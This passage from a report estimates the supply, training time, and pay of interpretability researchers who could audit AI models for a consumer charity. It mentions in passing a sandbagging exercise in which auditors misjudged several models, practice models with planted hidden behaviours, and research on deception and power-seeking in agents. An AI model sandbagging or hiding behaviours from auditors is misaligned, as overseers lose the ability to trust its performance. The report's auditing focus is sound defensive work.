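| Technion | Yonatan Belinkov |
| Tel Aviv University | Mor Geva |
| University of Maryland | Sarah Wiegreffe |

Several of them help run the field's meetings. The NeurIPS programme lists Wattenberg and Wiegreffe as organisers of the 2025 interpretability workshop, and Pavlick as an organiser of a related workshop that draws on cognitive science. The three Boston University academics served on the senior committee of NEMI (2026). A charity looking for an auditor, or for an academic to try to refute an auditor's findings, could reasonably start by writing to these nine people.

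The sizes of their groups are harder to establish because team pages often mix current students with visitors and people who have left, and a professor's students may work on several subjects. The employer count offers a rough guide. It includes twelve active university groups, each led by one academic, from across technical AI safety. They range from 3 to 15 FTEs and average just under 8. At eight people each, the nine missing groups would have 72 members. If half of them work mainly on interpretability, the groups add 36 people to the field.

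There must be many more such groups. The list of nine is weighted heavily towards New England, while the 2026 regional meeting also drew people from New York, Pennsylvania, California, the UK and the Netherlands, according to Boston University. The 2025 programme included a European counterpart to the National Deep Inference Fabric. The employer count also includes only one research group at a Chinese university, Peking University, although China has a large AI research community. It seems reasonable to assume that about 40 groups worldwide are missing, and possible that 100 are.

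### Putting the counts together

The table below combines the employer count with estimates for the people it leaves out. "Staff elsewhere" means interpretability researchers at Apollo, FAR AI, EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute. These four organizations have 89 FTEs in total, and the three columns assume that 10%, 20% or 40% of those FTEs do interpretability. The row for university groups assumes that 9, 40 or 100 groups are missing from the count, with four interpretability researchers each.

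| People outside frontier labs | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine interpretability organisations | 82 | 82 | 99 |
| Staff elsewhere | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| Missing university groups | 36 | 160 | 400 |
| Independent researchers | 12 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 139 | 300 | 615 |

The low figure for independent researchers assumes that 15% of the 80 unaffiliated people from 2022 do interpretability, about the same share as in organisations outside the frontier labs in the 2025 count. The high figure assumes that the number of independents doing interpretability has now reached 80, and the central figure is half the high figure.

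Nanda's estimate of a couple of hundred suggests that 300 is too high, especially since he included people at frontier labs, and Anthropic alone had about 40. The regional meeting suggests that 300 is too low, because its 78 presenters would be about a quarter of everyone in the world who does interpretability outside the labs. That is hard to believe even for a region with so many universities, although some presenters were probably students who will move on to other subjects. The 725 first authors at the 2026 workshop would support the high estimate if most of them worked outside the labs and had done the research themselves.

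A central estimate of 300 therefore seems defensible, but the truth could easily be half or twice as much.

### From researchers to lead auditors

Most of these 300 people could not run an audit on their own. No one has tested a representative sample, so any estimate of the share who could must rely on indirect evidence.

How often people publish is one indication of how many could do the work. McAleese applied Lotka's law, which describes how output varies among researchers, to posts on the Alignment Forum. The law predicts that if C people have published one item, about C/Xⁿ people have published X items. The best fit was n = 2.3. With 80 people at one post each, that gives about 16 people with two posts and 6 with three. Extended to higher counts, the law predicts that about 30% of all authors have published at least twice, 16% at least three times and 10% at least four times.

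Repeated publication is a reasonable sign that someone can work independently, since finishing several projects has probably required choosing techniques and abandoning a few hypotheses. The funnel below assumes that 20% of researchers could audit independently, with 10% and 30% as the low and high cases. However, forum posts take less work than papers, and AI tools have made it easier to build a long publication list. One person was first author on six submissions to the 2026 workshop.

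The sandbagging game is another reason to think 20% is optimistic. Trained staff at the AI Security Institute misjudged three of the five models, so a researcher with three good papers on machine translation shouldn't expect to do much better without practice.

The central case assumes that a quarter of independent auditors could lead an audit, which makes 15 people in the world. The low case uses a fifth and the high case a third. The central estimate implies more than 40 professors, who already plan and supervise research, but many of them have never tried to find an unknown fault or had to decide whether the evidence justifies accusing someone.

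The last step is to estimate how much time these people have. Company employees may need permission to take outside work, academics have teaching and students, and people on grants have promised their time to a funder. The central case assumes that leads could give outside audits 10% of their working time on average. For example, one freelancer might have half the year free, six academics might have eight weeks each, and the other eight leads might have no time. The low case is 2.5%, or a little over a week a year. The high case is 20%, or one day a week, which many American universities let professors spend on consulting.

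The calculation assumes 48 working weeks in a year and, as in the earlier budget, three weeks of a lead's time per audit.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers outside the labs | 139 | 300 | 615 |
| Share who could audit independently | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Independent auditors, including leads | 14 | 60 | 185 |
| Share of these who could lead | 20% | 25% | 33% |
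| Lead auditors | 3 | 15 | 62 |
| Share of their time free for outside audits | 2.5% | 10% | 20% |
| Weeks of lead time a year | 3 | 72 | 590 |
| Audits a year | 1 | 24 | 197 |

The estimates range from one audit to nearly 200, but a result between about 10 and 50 is more plausible. The ends of the range are very unlikely because they require the assumptions to be all pessimistic or all optimistic.

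In the central case, only leads are scarce. With the same 10% of their time free, the other 45 independent auditors would have 216 weeks a year, enough for 54 audits at four weeks each. The remaining 240 researchers could supply the supervised work for about 230 audits, if all of them had the technical skill. A charity would probably find people to run probes far more easily than someone to decide which probes to run and whether to believe the results.

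Even 24 is somewhat high, because the calculation assumes people can pool their free time. If each of the 15 leads had 4.8 weeks free, each could lead one three-week audit with 1.8 weeks left over, for a total of 15 audits. With the mix of freelancers and academics described above, the freelancer could lead eight audits and the six academics two each, for a total of 20. In the low case, none of the three leads would have enough time in a year to finish an audit.

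Auditors also have to be free when they are needed. An academic whose free time falls in July and August can't easily help with a complaint that arrives in October.

### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time, while keeping the others at their central values, shows where better information would help.

| Assumption | Range | Audits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leads' free time | 2.5% to 20% | 6 to 48 |
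| Researchers outside the labs | 139 to 615 | 11 to 49 |
| Share who could audit independently | 10% to 30% | 12 to 36 |
| Lead time per audit | 5 weeks to 2 weeks | 14 to 36 |
| Share of independent auditors who could lead | 20% to 33% | 19 to 32 |

The range for the lead's time per audit comes from the earlier estimate that an audit could take eight to twenty person-weeks, with the lead doing a quarter of the work.

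The assumption about free time has the largest effect, changing the answer by a factor of eight, and the least evidence behind it. Workshop organisers publish how many papers they receive, but nobody publishes how many weeks experienced researchers would give to a charity. A short survey could find out. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Sign up for the mech interp workshop directory!* (2025) already invited researchers to join a public directory so that they could arrange to meet at NeurIPS. A similar form could ask whether they had ever audited a model, whether their employer allowed outside work, and how many weeks they could offer in the next year. Respondents might promise more time than they later provide, so the survey should also ask how much outside work they did last year.

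The size of the field is a fairly close second, but adding researchers would increase the number of audits slowly. On the central assumptions, another hundred researchers would eventually include five leads with about five free weeks each, enough for roughly eight audits a year. If five existing leads who now have no free weeks agreed to set aside eight each, they would add ten audits a year.

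## How long training takes and how many people it produces

The consumer group could also train an auditor. Suppose it employs a data analyst who writes good Python, knows some basic machine learning, and wants to examine the shopping assistant's internals herself. Her training options take from a week to about five years. A few months of study could prepare her to run probes for someone else, but she would probably need three or four years to be ready to lead an audit.

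### One week at ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week course in London for people who can already program. Its eighth cohort, ARENA 8.0, met in May and June 2026. One week covered interpretability, and the others covered neural network basics (an optional refresher), reinforcement learning, evaluations of language models, and a final project. ARENA received 571 applications for this cohort, and 27 people started and 26 finished.

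During the interpretability week, participants work in pairs to build a small transformer and reproduce results from published papers. They fit probes, use sparse autoencoders and trace a well-known circuit that a small model uses to identify the recipient in a sentence about two people. On average, participants rated their interpretability skill at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and about 6.3 afterwards. The previous two cohorts, ARENA 6.0 and ARENA 7.0, gave broadly similar ratings.

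| | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Sept–Oct 2025 | Jan–Feb 2026 | May–June 2026 |
| Applications | about 280 | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Interpretability skill, self-rated | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.3 |
| Confidence in identifying circuits | 4.2 to 7.9 | 4.2 to 8.7 | 4.3 to 7.9 |
| Estimated weeks to learn the same alone | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

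A week is short for this material. Some people in the ARENA 6.0 cohort wanted to extend it to two weeks. ARENA then added exercises on linear probes and attribution graphs shortly before ARENA 8.0, where some participants said they had reached only about half of the material.

ARENA's report on the 7.0 cohort says the week turns beginners into "competent practitioners capable of contributing to interpretability research". The main evidence is participants' ratings of their own confidence after a week of exercises with known answers. These ratings don't measure whether someone can audit a model. Someone who has traced a published circuit with a teaching assistant nearby has good reason to feel more confident about circuits, but has not had to decide whether an unfamiliar model is hiding anything. The blue team in the sandbagging game was often wrong despite being confident.

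People also change how they use the scale as they learn. Some participants in ARENA 6.0 said the course had shown them how much they hadn't known at the start, which would mean their first ratings were too high and understated their improvement. This also makes cohorts hard to compare. The 8.0 cohort came from a much larger pool of applicants than the 7.0 cohort but finished with a lower average rating. It may have learned less, or its members, nearly half of whom had or were pursuing PhDs, may have rated themselves more strictly.

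A small blind test would be more informative. ARENA could give each participant two unfamiliar models to judge at the start of the course and two more at the end, some with a planted behaviour and some clean. The 26 participants would give 52 verdicts each time. A rise from 50% to 70% correct would be just large enough that chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The week on evaluations may be equally useful to the consumer group, since black-box questioning is a supervised auditor's largest task. Participants rated their skill in evaluations at 3.7 before ARENA 8.0 and 7.3 after. But some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance. Someone comparing the assistant's kettle recommendations with its base model's would need to know how to do both.

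After ARENA, the analyst could probably fit a probe while referring to the exercises. She would need more practice before a lead auditor could trust her to notice when the probe had learned the wrong thing.

### Weekend courses and self-study

If the analyst can't leave her job for five weeks, she could look for a part-time course. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, taught parts of ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. It accepted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 completed the 14 weeks. Five of the weeks covered transformers and interpretability. Each covered about one day of ARENA material, so TARA participants saw roughly as much interpretability as ARENA participants do. They also studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week between sessions.

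ARENA publishes its exercises online, so the analyst could do them alone. But TARA participants estimated, on average, only a 41.8% chance of completing the curriculum on their own. One ARENA 8.0 participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, more than learning it faster. Participants' estimate of the time needed to learn ARENA's interpretability material on their own has fallen from 3.5 weeks to 2.4 over three cohorts. Better AI tutors could explain some of the fall, but the estimates are guesses and ARENA doesn't give a reason for the change.

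Neel Nanda's timetable for newcomers is much longer than either course. He allows at most a month, or about 200 working hours, for the basics. The learner then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, with at least an hour after each one to review what went wrong. After that, the learner works in sprints of one to two weeks. Nanda's default is to drop the project at the end of each sprint unless it looks really promising.

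Short projects let a learner make many mistakes and discover them quickly. At three days each, the analyst could finish six or seven in a month. Some should be audits of models with known hidden behaviours, such as the 56 in AuditBench (Sheshadri et al.). She could spend two days on a model, write down her conclusion and her confidence in it, and then look up the answer. This would give her quick feedback on judgments that ordinary research may take months to correct, without a senior researcher having to mark every attempt.

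One month each of basics, mini-projects and practice audits should be enough to prepare a trainee to audit under supervision. This is about 520 hours at 40 hours a week. At TARA's pace of roughly 11 hours a week, including a full Saturday, the same training would take nearly a year.

### MATS and its extension

An independent auditor needs longer projects, preferably critiqued by an experienced researcher. The largest programme of this kind in AI safety is MATS, a full-time fellowship in Berkeley and London. MATS says it supported 446 fellows in four years, or about 110 a year. In 2026 it began moving to three cohorts a year. Its first autumn cohort runs from 28 September to 4 December, and a 12-week winter cohort starts in January 2027.

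According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, the main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and fellows should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan the project and get past obstacles. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, during which they work more independently. MATS accepts about 80% of extension applicants and has said that about 75% of all fellows continue.

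A beginner would find it hard to get into MATS. In the introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, the host says that applicants in practice need some tangible research output. The analyst would therefore have to turn one of her mini-projects into something public before applying.

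*MATS fellow selection* (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for the summer 2026 cohort, an offer rate of 5.5%. The analysis may be unreliable because it is unsigned, appears to be machine-generated and isn't on MATS's own website. It also reports that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got into three cohorts but not how highly mentors later rated them. If so, the consumer group has another reason to test applicants' judgment separately from their programming.

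It isn't clear how many MATS fellows learn interpretability. None of the program's seven research tracks, which include Empirical, Theory and Biosecurity, is specifically for interpretability. Anthropic's mentors, for example, offer projects on model internals, security and model welfare. The calculations below assume that 20% of fellows work mainly on interpretability, with a range of 10% to 35%.

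Nanda, who mentors at MATS, says people who are completely new to interpretability can often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months of joining his group. His fellows go through an unusually demanding selection. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* describes an initial exploration phase, after which most participants don't advance to the research phase. Among those who didn't advance in one cohort, five found a different MATS mentor, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their short projects.

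Older figures for MATS as a whole are less impressive but still good. Of the 36 people in its spring 2024 extension, 27 (75%) published their results in some form, and about 15 (43%) had work accepted at a conference. They had completed an extension as well as the main programme, and they worked on many subjects besides interpretability. Conference acceptance is also a noisy measure of quality. Nanda cites a NeurIPS experiment suggesting that a second committee would have rejected half of the papers chosen for special attention.

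A good paper is incomplete evidence that its author can audit, because researchers usually choose the problems they write about. Three months at MATS should be enough for a fellow to learn to audit very well under supervision. The extension could prepare them to audit independently, provided they also practise on models without knowing what, if anything, is wrong with them.

### Smaller fellowships and the PhD

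Other programmes offer mentored research to people who don't get into MATS. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, some of them in interpretability. In one, led by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at Berkeley, participants look for internal signs of deception and power-seeking in AI agents, which is fairly close to an audit. EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* is an online programme for people with little research experience. Its topics include interpretability, and participants get credit for work that may lead to a publication. Either programme could give the analyst the public project she needs for a MATS application, but one short project is unlikely to prepare her to work independently.

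A PhD is the longest route, usually lasting four to six years, or three to four in Britain. It gives students a supervisor throughout and enough time to pursue a wrong hypothesis for months, discover the mistake and try again. People tend to learn the skills on Nanda's list that take longest to learn this way. Nanda doesn't have a PhD and thinks trying to get one would have made his career far less successful, but he says academia's apprenticeship system works. When he began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made.

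New PhD graduates in interpretability might still need several months of audit practice, but they should be able to work independently, and a few could soon lead an audit.

The consumer group might do better to look for people with PhDs in other sciences. ARENA 8.0 had participants with backgrounds in epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. An epidemiologist already knows how to look for confounding, which is much like the problem with the probe that detects kettles. Nanda warns that researchers from other fields have to relearn some of their instincts, but expects them to learn faster than beginners. Such a person may need closer to one year of further training than five.

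### Why more beginner courses would not be enough

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what AI safety organisations need. Many organisations had talented junior applicants but lacked senior people to supervise them. Because each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, organisations preferred to hire people who needed little supervision. That makes it hard for juniors to get the experience they need to become senior researchers.

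Interviewees also said that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision. The consumer group therefore can't assume that an applicant who completed a successful summer project with a famous mentor can audit without supervision.

The study reports impressions rather than a count. MATS chose the organisations, which included frontier labs and policy groups, and it has an interest in the conclusion that fellowships are valuable. MATS's own growth also seems to contradict the claim that mentors are scarce. Its number of mentors has grown faster than its number of fellows, according to figures from its winter 2023–24 review, its summer 2024 summary, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*.

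| MATS cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 2.3 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be MATS mentors, about twice as many as took part. Evidently many researchers are willing to give a fellow an hour a week for one summer. Junior employees need much more supervision, because somebody has to choose their projects, check their results and take responsibility for their mistakes all year. Many MATS mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so although they can train outsiders, they can't supervise an independent audit of their own employer's model.

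Supervising one trainee for a few hours a week can take up most of a lead auditor's free time. At the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that hosts MATS fellows, mentors often spend two or three hours a week with each fellow. At three hours a week for 48 weeks, a lead auditor would spend 144 hours, or 3.6 working weeks, on a single trainee. In the central estimate, lead auditors have an average of 4.8 free weeks a year. A lead with that much time would have 1.2 weeks left, too little to lead an audit, which takes about three weeks.

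Mentoring could eventually add more audits than it displaces. If a quarter of independent auditors go on to lead, and each lead has time for an average of 1.6 audits a year, a successful trainee adds an average of 0.4 audits a year. At that rate, it would take three years from the time the trainee could have become a lead to make up for the 1.2 audits that the 3.6 weeks of mentoring would otherwise have supported.

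Leads are already much scarcer than people who can do supervised work, and more beginner courses would do little to change that. If TARA reached its goal of training more than 1,000 people a year, there would be many more supervised auditors but hardly any more leads at first. More graduates would then compete for the same places in mentored programmes. ARENA's applications doubled between its sixth and eighth cohorts, while its intake stayed just under 30.

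Beginner courses still help somewhat to increase the supply of senior people. A larger pool of trainees might include more of the rare people who become independent quickly, and a well-prepared junior takes up less of a supervisor's time. Courses could help most by including practice audits with published answers, which give trainees feedback without a mentor. Supervisors could then focus on cases where the trainee was confident but wrong.

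### From programmer to lead auditor

No one has followed a group of trainees from their first course to their first independent audit, so the table below combines the lengths of existing programmes with assumptions about how long the remaining steps take. It assumes the trainee is a competent programmer who knows basic machine learning and studies full-time. The fast column is meant for someone with research experience in another science.

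| Stage (months) | Fast | Central | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the basics | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Do mini-projects | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Practise on models with published answers | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total to supervised auditor** | **1.5** | **3** | **5** |
| Complete a mentored research project | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Do longer research with less supervision | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Audit unfamiliar models in blind tests | 1 | 3 | 4 |
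| **Total to independent auditor** | **11** | **18** | **24** |
| Help run real audits and supervise others | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| **Total to lead auditor** | **23** | **42** | **60** |

The research stages follow MATS's main programme and extension. Three months of blind tests would cover about a dozen models at a week each. The final stage is the most uncertain. It is based on the assumption that a future lead needs to work on several audits from start to finish, including at least one where the client's suspicion was wrong and one where the company objected. At about two months per audit, two years is enough time for that, even with gaps between commissions.

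These totals include only time spent learning. Applications to MATS closed nearly four months before the start of the autumn 2026 cohort and four and a half months before the start of the winter cohort. Someone who has to wait for a place, or apply twice, could easily take two years to become independent instead of 18 months. If the consumer group's analyst started now, she could run tests on the assistant early next year, investigate its internals without close supervision in 2028, and lead an audit in about 2030.

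AI tools may shorten some of these stages. Nanda noticed a striking improvement in his MATS fellows over six months and thinks better AI coding help was a good part of the reason. The basics and mini-projects would probably shrink the most because they involve so much programming, but they take up only two of the 42 months in the central case. Trainees would still need to learn when to distrust a result, even if they could program faster.

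### What training costs

ARENA's cost has to be inferred from a grant. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended £817,200 for ARENA but did not say which cohorts the money would cover. It probably covered the fifth, sixth and seventh, because the grant followed an earlier one in July 2024 and ARENA describes its seventh cohort as part of its "2025 grant period".

The sixth and seventh cohorts had 56 participants in total. If the fifth had 28, the grant comes to about £9,700 per person across the three cohorts. The figure would be £14,600 if the grant covered only the sixth and seventh, and £7,400 if it covered the eighth as well as the other three. These figures leave out any other funding and the wages participants gave up. Some of the money may have gone on teaching materials that people elsewhere now use.

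TARA spent A$899 (a little over £400) per participant and estimated that each extra student would cost A$382 until it needed another teaching assistant. It used free venues and volunteer organisers, so its costs would rise if it had to pay for either.

MATS costs far more per person because it pays people to do research. Fellows in autumn 2026 receive a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, or about $30,000 over ten weeks. During the extension, the stipend rises to $7,680 a month and the computing budget stays the same, so six months would cost about $94,000 and twelve months about $188,000. The program and extension together cost about $124,000 to $218,000 per fellow, excluding housing, meals, staff and mentors' time, though some fellows won't spend their whole computing budget.

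If a third of the fellows who do interpretability in the extension become independent auditors, the cost per auditor is about $370,000 to $650,000. That money also funds research and trains people for other jobs. But a funder who mainly wants auditors could get them more cheaply by paying people who have already finished the extension to practise auditing. At the extension's rates, three months of blind tests would cost $47,000 per person, or about $700,000 for 15 people, plus the cost of building the test models.

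### New independent auditors each year

MATS probably produces more potential independent auditors than any other single programme. The central case is based on three cohorts of 100 fellows a year, fewer than the 120 in summer 2026 because the autumn and winter cohorts may be smaller. If 20% work on interpretability and 75% of those take an extension, 45 people a year complete the research training. If a third of them become independent auditors, MATS produces 15 a year. That share is set below the 43% of the spring 2024 group who had work accepted at a conference, because auditing requires skills that writing a paper may not test.

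The low case assumes 240 fellows a year, of whom 10% do interpretability, 75% take an extension and 20% of those succeed. The high case assumes 360 fellows a year, of whom 35% do interpretability, 80% take an extension and 50% of those succeed.

The central estimate of 40 uncounted university groups implies about 120 interpretability researchers besides the professors. If 100 of them are PhD students who take five years each, 20 graduate every year, and half of those, or 10, might be able to audit independently. The low case has five graduates a year, of whom 30% could audit, and the high case has 50, of whom 60% could.

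| New independent auditors a year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 4 | 15 | 50 |
| PhDs | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Other fellowships and self-study | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Minus people counted twice | −1 | −5 | −15 |
| Total | 6 | 25 | 75 |

The figures for other routes and for double counting are guesses. Double counting occurs because some people do MATS during a PhD and many take more than one fellowship. The high total is unlikely because most interpretability trainees currently get little practice in finding unknown faults. For the same reason, the true number could be well below 25, even if just as many people finish their research training.

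Twenty-five new auditors a year is a lot compared with the central estimate of 60 independent auditors now working outside the frontier labs. If all 25 stayed outside the labs and kept auditing, the total would rise by over 40% in a year. At McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year, it would rise by only about 13 people. If the supply of auditors grows at that rate, roughly half of each year's new auditors go to frontier labs or other work, or replace people who leave.

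## Hiring auditors against frontier-lab pay

Perhaps 25 people a year learn to audit independently, and the consumer group needs only one or two of them. But it has to compete for them with frontier labs, start-ups, governments and some nonprofits that pay surprisingly well. Many of these employers publish pay ranges, so the group can check what they offer before it writes a job description.

### What employers advertised in 2026

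Anthropic advertised the highest salaries. In January 2026, it advertised a *Research Scientist, Interpretability* post at $315,000 to $560,000. By June, according to a job board's copy of the advertisement, the range was $350,000 to $850,000, an increase of 11% at the bottom and 52% at the top. The increase may not have covered the whole team, since the June range for the *Research Engineer, Interpretability* post was still $315,000 to $560,000.

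OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability* advertisement listed a range of $295,000 to $445,000. Google's base salaries were much lower. Its *Research Scientist, Mechanistic Interpretability, Special Projects* post paid $147,000 to $211,000 before bonus and equity. That job is in Google's Technology & Society organisation, outside DeepMind, but it involves work close to auditing, such as using activation patching to reduce hidden objectives. DeepMind's base salaries look similar. Its *Research Scientist, Interpretability of LLMs* post paid $141,000 to $202,000 in 2025, and its *Research Scientist, Information Quality* post, which is outside interpretability, paid $174,000 to $252,000 in April 2026.

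Two American nonprofits pay more than that. Transluce, which builds tools for overseeing AI systems, offered $250,000 to $500,000 for a *Research Engineer* to train AI assistants that detect unexpected behaviour from a model's activations. METR, which measures AI capabilities and risks, offered $286,000 to $503,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. Among the companies, Goodfire offered $200,000 to $400,000 for a *Research Scientist*. In London, Apollo Research offered £100,000 to £200,000 for an *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*.

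Governments pay less. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expected to pay £85,000 to £95,000 for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* post on its Model Transparency team, which worked on the sandbagging game. UK AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which paid $121,785 to $197,200 for its *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) post.

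| Employer and type of work | Place and date (2026) | Background wanted | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, interpretability | San Francisco, June | Strong research record | $350,000–850,000 |
| METR, evaluations | Berkeley, August | Strong software engineer | $286,000–503,000 |
| Transluce, interpretability | San Francisco, June | Experience of training models | $250,000–500,000 |
| OpenAI, interpretability | San Francisco, June | Two years of research engineering | $295,000–445,000 |
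| Goodfire, interpretability | San Francisco, April | PhD or equivalent, two years' experience | $200,000–400,000 |
| Apollo Research, evaluations | London, April | Scientist or engineer | £100,000–200,000 ($135,000–270,000) |
| Google DeepMind, information quality | US, April | Research scientist | $174,000–252,000 |
| Google, interpretability | Mountain View | PhD or equivalent, one paper submitted | $147,000–211,000 |
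| NIST, evaluations | US, February | Peer-reviewed research | $121,785–197,200 |
| UK AISI, interpretability and evaluations | London, June | Any level, with public work | £85,000–95,000 ($115,000–128,000) |

The dollar figures for London use Apollo's own conversion rate of about $1.35 to the pound.

Transluce and METR both advertised higher top salaries than OpenAI. METR describes its base salaries on its *Careers* page as competitive with those at top AI labs. So a nonprofit can pay interpretability researchers well if its funders agree, and the consumer group can't assume that people at nonprofits already work for low salaries. An auditor who leaves Transluce for the consumer group might take nearly as large a salary cut as one who leaves OpenAI.

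But these ranges don't show what a particular candidate would be offered. Anthropic's $850,000 is presumably for someone with a long record, and a person fresh from a fellowship might not get the job at all. Nearly all the American private employers are in or near San Francisco, where housing is expensive. Several of the posts involve evaluations rather than interpretability, but they attract many of the same people.

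Almost any of these jobs would be a large raise for someone finishing their training. The MATS extension stipend works out to about $92,000 a year. The bottom of Anthropic's range is nearly four times that, and the bottom of Goodfire's is more than double. Even UK AISI would pay about 25% more than the stipend.

### Equity and bonuses

Companies offer more than salary. Anthropic's packages include equity, meaning shares or rights to them, and may include incentive pay. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) advertisement lists "generous equity" and bonuses for eligible staff. Google offers a bonus and equity, and Goodfire offers equity. A machine-written summary of an Apollo post on the Effective Altruism job board also mentions equity. None of these employers gives an amount, so readers can't work out from the advertisements how much more a lab pays than a nonprofit.

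A nonprofit could match a lab's salary and still offer much less in total, since it has no shares to give. Suppose a lab offers a researcher a salary of $400,000 and shares worth $1 million, which she receives in equal parts over four years. Her package is worth $650,000 a year if the share price stays the same, $900,000 if it doubles as soon as she joins, and $525,000 if it halves. If the lab is a private company, she may not be able to sell her shares when she wants to.

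Auditors who used to work at a lab may still own shares in an AI company, which gives them a financial interest in the outcome when they audit a model made by that company or a competitor. A charity should ask applicants about such shares and repeat the question each year. It could sensibly follow NIST, which requires its AI researchers to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and annually after that.

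The same applies to firms. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, and Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, is a Goodfire customer. Neither connection would necessarily disqualify Goodfire from auditing a shopping assistant.

### A year's budget for the consumer group

Suppose the consumer group wants a permanent team with one lead auditor, one independent auditor and one supervised auditor. The table below shows what that team would cost at four pay levels.

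The civil-society salaries are assumptions. They put the lead near the bottom of NIST's range and the independent auditor slightly above the MATS extension stipend. The government column uses the midpoints of three UK AISI pay bands. The other two columns use the top, middle and bottom of Transluce's and Anthropic's pay ranges. A lab would probably not hire a supervised auditor into the post Anthropic's range covers, so the last column is only a rough guide to the cost of matching lab pay.

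Taxes, pensions and benefits add 25% to salaries in every column. This is probably an overestimate for the highest salaries, because some employer taxes have a ceiling. The computing budget is $8,000 a month, the amount MATS gives one fellow. Another $50,000 covers lawyers, recruitment and travel.

| Thousands of dollars | Civil society | UK government | Nonprofit research | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
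| Lead auditor | 120 | 148 | 500 | 850 |
| Independent auditor | 95 | 122 | 375 | 600 |
| Supervised auditor | 75 | 95 | 250 | 350 |
| Taxes, pensions and benefits | 73 | 91 | 281 | 450 |
| Computing | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Lawyers, recruitment and travel | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **509** | **602** | **1,552** | **2,396** |

The team costs about half a million dollars a year at civil-society rates, three times as much at nonprofit-research rates, and nearly five times as much at lab rates excluding equity.

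The team could do at most nine audits a year, because each audit takes five of the supervised auditor's 48 working weeks. At that volume, each audit would cost about $57,000 at civil-society rates or $172,000 at nonprofit-research rates, but the consumer group has only one suspicious assistant to audit.

An audit takes twelve person-weeks. Paying staff for only those weeks, plus two months of computing and $10,000 for a lawyer, would cost about $55,000 at civil-society rates, $137,000 at nonprofit-research rates and $200,000 at lab rates. A contractor would also have to cover overheads and the gaps between jobs. If that added 50% to the staff cost, the nonprofit-research total would rise to about $192,000.

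The next table shows what these costs would mean for charities of different sizes, before any contractor's markup.

| Charity's annual income | Team at civil-society rates | Team at nonprofit-research rates | One audit at nonprofit-research rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 51% | 155% | 14% |
| $5 million | 10% | 31% | 3% |
| $25 million | 2% | 6% | Under 1% |

For a charity with an income of $5 million, one audit is a serious but manageable expense, while a permanent team on competitive pay would take nearly a third of its income. A grant could help, but it would have to be large. Open Philanthropy's grant to ARENA was about $1.1 million, and the same amount would support the team for about two years at civil-society rates, or eight and a half months at nonprofit-research rates.

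The consumer group should therefore pay experienced people for a few weeks of work instead of recruiting a team. This would also be faster. Apollo aims for new staff to start two to three months after their first interview, and the whole audit should take only eight weeks.

Consumer groups that expected to commission audits regularly could share a team. If four groups split the nonprofit-research budget equally, each would pay $388,000 and could commission two audits a year. They would have to agree in advance whose case came first.

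A charity that hires an auditor will have to fit the salary into its own pay scale. UK AISI has a useful method, which is to add a technical allowance to the ordinary civil-service salary. At the level it expects for the Model Transparency post, the salary is £44,195 and the allowance is £40,805 to £50,805, which roughly doubles the pay. The institute also pays 28.97% of the basic salary, but not of the allowance, into the employee's pension. A charity could create a similar allowance without raising everyone else's pay, but other staff might still resent the difference, and trustees might have to explain why an auditor earns more than the director. Specialist nonprofits also have large pay differences. The range for Transluce's People Operations Manager post was $150,000 to $200,000, entirely below the range for the research engineer.

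The charity should also budget for testing applicants. METR pays candidates for work tests and for in-person trials, which typically last about two days. The ten-model test described earlier takes about ten days, and few people with other offers would do it unpaid. Paying a candidate for the long test at the rate of a $95,000 salary would cost about $4,000, so the charity might give everyone the shorter exercises and keep it for one or two finalists.

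### Where trained people go

Some people who learn to audit do not join a lab, but the proportion is uncertain. MATS said in an announcement for its ninth cohort that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, including more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, UK AISI, RAND, METR, Apollo and other organisations.

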